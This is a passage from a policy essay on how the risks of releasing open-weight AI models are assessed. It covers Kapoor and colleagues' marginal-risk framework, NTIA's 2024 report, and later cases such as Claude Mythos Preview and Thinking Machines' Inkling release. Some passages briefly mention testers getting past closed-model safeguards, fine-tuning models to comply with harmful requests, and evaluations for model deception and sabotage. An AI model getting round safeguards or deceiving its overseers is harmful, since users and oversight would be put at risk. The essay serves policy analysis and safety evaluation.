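Kapoor and colleagues also carried out two preliminary analyses, one of software that automatically finds security flaws and the other of non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images digitally altered without the consent of the people shown.

Both problems predate foundation models. Hackers have long used automated tools to find flaws, and they need only one that works, while defenders have to protect against them all. People used Photoshop to make sexual images of others long before Stable Diffusion, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. A software company can already search its own code for flaws, pay outsiders to report them and add further layers of protection, but a person in a fake image depends mostly on platforms to take it down.

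The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for security flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed models would be much safer, since a request to find a flaw can come from a programmer who wants to fix it. They gave ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 code with a known flaw, and both found it. The example illustrates why the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell harmless requests from malicious ones, though one example cannot show that the two models are equally useful to attackers.

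*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found clear evidence of harm from intimate imagery. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the fine-tuned model, others need little skill to use it. Developers of closed models can enforce restrictions on such images, but users of open models can easily get around them. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had already described this kind of harm as better documented than others.

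Defenders can also use open models to find and repair flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The authors therefore judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. This judgment depended on defenders continuing to have better tools and to invest in using them, and on improved models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. An open release alone does not give defenders better tools than attackers, because both receive the same model.

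For intimate imagery, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and defence to be hard. Some image models can run on a phone, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible, and people will go on misusing those already released. They instead recommended acting against models made specifically for such images and against the distribution of the images themselves. Acting against such models has proved difficult. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, 96% of them targeting women. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, although the hosting sites' terms prohibited them. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

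### What missing evidence means

The intimate-imagery case also shows that an incomplete study does not mean the risk is low. Lakatos's study of such images did not address two of the six steps and only partly addressed three others, yet Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk.

Evidence about open models is also harder to collect, since their developers cannot see most of the use. A lack of known cases of misuse is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for an open model than for a closed one whose developer monitors its use. Kapoor and colleagues called for more research and better tracing of how people use models. They advised policymakers to consider further measures if the marginal risk proved significant once there was less uncertainty. Developers could continue to publish weights in the meantime, which is a policy choice that the lack of evidence cannot show to be right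 or wrong.

The authors said that their framework could not determine whether a developer should release a model. It has no method for weighing marginal risk against the benefits of release, or for measuring what society loses if the developer keeps the model closed. A developer could complete all six steps for an image generator, find a considerable risk and still not know whether to release the generator.

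The framework also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. This matters more for open models, which a developer cannot withdraw when it discovers a new danger. The framework cannot make organisations cooperate either. To reduce the harm from intimate imagery, for example, model developers would have to work with one another, with social media companies and with sites such as Civitai.

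In a footnote, the authors excluded "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems escape human control. One author, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, saw the focus on the present as a strength. In the Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, he hoped for a debate based on "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". Seger and colleagues, by contrast, were concerned with highly capable models, including ones that did not yet exist. They concluded that developers should not open-source such a model, at least initially, if its risks were extreme enough to outweigh its benefits.

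## The policy case for open weights and how it has held up

In December 2023, about two months before the paper with the six steps appeared, Bommasani, Kapoor, Liang and seven colleagues published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief on what marginal risk should mean for policy. They urged policymakers to support open models and fund better research on their risks, and warned that rules written for AI in general could unintentionally damage open models. The same ten researchers restated the argument in the journal *Science* in October 2024, under the same title.

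### Rules that weigh more on open developers

The brief's main argument is that a law can apply the same rules to all developers and still burden open ones more. Open developers have less control over a model once they release it, and they often have less money than the large companies that keep their models closed.

Bommasani and colleagues feared that a bill from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had written to Meta about LLaMA, would discourage developers from publishing weights. The bill, they thought, could make developers liable for illegal content that people generate with their models or with altered versions of them. Closed developers can filter requests and close accounts, and some were already confident enough to promise customers protection against copyright claims, but an open developer could be sued over a version that a stranger had fine-tuned. Bommasani and colleagues did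 not discuss who should compensate victims if developers were not liable.

Watermarking raises a similar problem. Official codes from the United States, Canada, China and the G7 encouraged watermarks or similar ways to recognise machine-made content. But the watermarks then available for language models did not survive fine-tuning, so developers of open models could not guarantee that they would remain. The paper described tracking the origin of trustworthy content as more promising, because it requires cooperation only from people acting in good faith.

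They objected to licensing for a different reason. The proposals they had in mind would require developers to get permission to release models that take a great deal of computing power to train. But the best-documented harm came from image models that take far less, so the requirement would not apply to them. This is a good reason not to expect licensing to stop abuse imagery, but it does not show that licensing would fail against biological or cyber risks, which are more likely to come from the largest models.

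The paper did favour some regulation. It noted that a developer who publishes its training data is easier to sue over copyright than one who uses the same data without disclosing it, and suggested that mandatory disclosure could correct this in some cases.

They also argued that governments could often do more by acting at a later "choke point", a stage many attempts at harm must pass through. For example, companies that sell genetic material can screen their customers, much as platforms and operating systems already act against disinformation and phishing.

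The argument is weaker for two of the harms in the brief, voice-cloning scams and sexual images of real people. Closed developers can deter the scams by requiring a credit card and tracing a recording to the user who made it. Their safeguards also work relatively well against the images, though the brief left open whether action against platforms would be more effective.

The brief states that the lack of rigorous evidence "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk". It links to the May 2022 post on release but does not mention the review board.

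### What the US government took up

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report from NTIA on open models, and NTIA asked for public comments. Liang, Bommasani and 19 others, including the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the computer scientist Dawn Song, submitted a comment on 27 March 2024, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. They wrote in a personal capacity.

They asked NTIA to have federal agencies assess marginal risk, to fund research on it, and to make such assessments part of government purchasing. They also suggested that policymakers consider requiring developers to disclose information to the government and the public. But they wrote that, except for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, "substantive requirements for foundation model developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence".

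NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, set indicators and thresholds, and keep the option of restricting some models later. Bommasani described this as a "wait-and-see period" in Tech Brew's *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI* (2024).

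The agency adopted marginal risk as its test but defined it more narrowly than the researchers had. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already published.

For the second condition, the president's order specified at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA set the threshold at ten billion. The image models that people use to make sexual images of children are well below that size, as NTIA acknowledged, so the report oddly excluded the models behind the harm with the strongest evidence.

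In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), Bommasani said that the work on marginal risk had informed NTIA's report and shaped the American approach, which continued under President Trump. The reasoning in NTIA's report is consistent with that account, although NTIA wrote that commenters in general had supported a marginal-risk analysis.

### Three objections

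Publishing weights is irreversible, so it is risky to wait for proof of danger before restricting them. Holding back a harmless model for six months only delays its release, but a developer that publishes a model and then finds it dangerous can do little about the copies. The second mistake worried Seger and colleagues, who wanted developers to withhold highly capable models if the risks were extreme. NTIA conceded much of the point, warning that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after the model's release.

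In 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), and Anthropic had to comply. No such order could recall Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published that July. But James Landay, a director of Stanford HAI, took the episode to show that people who rely on closed models can lose them in a political dispute.

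The best reply to the objection is NTIA's proposal to use closed models as an early warning. If the strongest closed model can do something dangerous, open models will probably be able to do it later, so the government has time to prepare. How much time depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA spoke of "months or years" in 2024, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average at about four months. In that time an agency would have to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out, and the response might not bind foreign developers.

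A second objection concerns the burden of proof, which the 2024 comment placed on those who wanted to restrict open models. Critics can reply that it belongs with the developer, who knows the model best and chooses to take an irreversible step. Under the staged releases that Liang and colleagues recommended in 2022, whoever wanted to widen access had to show that the conditions had been met.

Bommasani argued that a government needs a justification to "impose a greater burden on open models". This is reasonable for rules that single out open models, but Bommasani also applied it to neutral rules that happen to burden open developers more, citing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Many safety rules depend on control over a model after release, so the principle could require governments to prove the case for most of them before adopting them.

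Proof of harm may also be hard to get. In Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024), Bommasani said that malicious use rarely leaves clear evidence. Investigators may know that someone is interfering in an election without knowing who, or whether they used a language model. If so, a government that waits for proof of harm could wait a long time even when the harm is real. Bommasani has since taken a broader view of what should count as evidence. In the 2025 interview with Stanford HAI, he noted that economic policy relies partly on forecasts, and called for a standard that balances real-world data with theory.

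The third objection is that the baseline drifts. Suppose a government allows any release that adds no more than 10 points to some measure of risk. Six developers publish models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last and each adding 5 points to the existing risk. All six pass, yet together they add 30 points. If the government had compared every model with the risk before the first release, it would have stopped the third, which brought the total increase to 15.

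The figures assume that the models' risks can be added together. If all six models gave criminals the same help, the total might be little more than 5 points. The moving baseline makes sense for a developer deciding about one model, because once five models are public, withholding the sixth prevents only the 5 points it would add. A government deciding on a policy for all developers can still prevent most of the 30 points, so it should also track the total.

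NTIA's third condition is defined using the moving baseline. The agency seems to have seen the danger, because it added that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. The six-step framework avoids this problem if the analyst chooses a fixed baseline, as in the study of child sexual abuse material.

### Evidence since the 2024 paper

The finding about sexual imagery has held up. In October 2024 Bommasani told Tech Brew that the evidence of marginal risk was already comprehensive and that the harm had become more severe. He cited an estimate from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that the volume of child sexual abuse material online had grown about tenfold in 12 to 18 months.

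He was less sure about voice cloning, because the models had improved and it was unclear whether existing defences against scams could cope. He had seen nothing that materially strengthened the case on biological weapons, though he said newer models, including OpenAI's o1, needed watching. Besides the RAND and OpenAI studies, he mentioned work by the UK's AI Safety Institute with broadly similar results. The studies measured what language models added to a search engine, not what open weights add to a closed model. They are also weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

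The largest change has been in cybersecurity, where the clearest evidence comes from a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks without human guidance. The AI company Thinking Machines cites this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* as an example of the risks of publishing weights.

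In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, provided that better models did not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become dramatically better at finding flaws. It is less clear whether the balance has changed, and Thinking Machines regards the net effect as uncertain. The 2024 judgement therefore needs reassessing before anyone applies it to current models.

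Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview also weakens the 2024 argument that a closed developer cannot easily tell attackers from programmers. Anthropic avoided this problem by first giving the model only to a small group of trusted organisations, so that they could prepare their defences. A developer of an open model can restrict access in this way before it publishes the weights, but not afterwards.

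Thinking Machines' release of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026 is a useful case for examining how developers now apply marginal risk. Before publishing the weights, the company ran its own evaluations, including tests of knowledge and practical skill in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and another, Apollo Research, looked for deception and sabotage by the model.

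For the third test, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. This is stricter than checking whether the original model refuses. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open models on dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk "beyond what existing open-weight models already pose".

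This is an example of the moving baseline. The tests support the claim that Inkling was no more dangerous than models people could already download, but they do not show whether those models had themselves made attacks easier than in 2024, which one would need to know to update the earlier findings. The company partly recognised this problem. It called such a finding important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use. For stronger models, it favours staged release, with the weights published only if the evidence supports it.

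Developers may also be able to make open models safer before release. Thinking Machines points to 2025 research in which developers removed documents about biological and other weapons from a model's training data. The model then did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge but about as well on unrelated tasks. Users can't undo this removal as simply as they can switch off a trained refusal, although a capable model might be able to work out what the developer removed.

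The political argument has moved on to Chinese models. Kimi K3 set off a debate about banning them in the United States (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*). On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against "premature restrictions". The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms. According to Mozilla, a signatory, Washington had considered a ban and decided against it by September. American policy thus remained close to the Stanford researchers' recommendations, though competition with China now mattered at least as much to the debate as marginal risk.

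### Where Liang and Bommasani stand now

Liang has become a more outspoken advocate of openness. In Air Street Press's *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, an interview from around autumn 2024, he said there was no trade-off between openness and safety, and that "openness is essential for safety". He argued that outsiders need access to a model to understand it and build defences, and that testers routinely get past the safeguards of closed models within hours. He accepted that people can misuse open models, but saw little compelling evidence of marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, though he thought this could change and should be monitored.

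Liang also compared open models to Linux and other open-source software, which he considers more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison has limits because users have good reason to install developers' fixes for flaws in Linux, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Testers can defeat a closed model's safeguards, but that does not make the safeguards worthless.

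Liang considers open weights only "a partial improvement" because researchers also need the training data and code. He has since created Marin, a project to develop foundation models entirely in public, which he presented in an invited talk, *Marin*, at a machine-learning conference in April 2026. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists the project among the few that release their data and code as well as their weights. Liang also signed The ATOM Project, a public appeal for open models, as did Miles Brundage, who had commented on the 2022 proposal while at OpenAI.

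Liang also has a commercial tie to open models. He co-founded Together AI, which sells cloud services for running and adapting them. In *The Frontier is Open*, a post for the company, Zedlewski (2025) named him as one of five founders and gave the company's age as three years, so it already existed when the 2023 brief came out. The brief mentions Together AI twice as an example of an open developer, but its author note lists only Liang's Stanford posts. The 2024 comment to NTIA lists no affiliations. Liang's role is public, since both the Air Street interview and the programme for his 2026 talk mention it. His role doesn't show why he holds his views, but the brief should have disclosed it to policymakers.

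The European Commission appointed Bommasani as an independent chair to help implement the EU's AI Act. The act largely exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose "systemic risk", in which case open and closed developers have the same significant obligations. Bommasani called this an interesting approach in his 2024 interview with Tech Brew. He also expected that governments might address sexual imagery through specific measures rather than rules for all models.

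In the 2025 interview, Bommasani described his work on foundation models and marginal risk as part of a shift from building AI to governing it. He again called for legal protection for outside testers but did not mention the 2022 review board. Liang did not mention the board to Air Street Press either, and neither said his view of release had changed.
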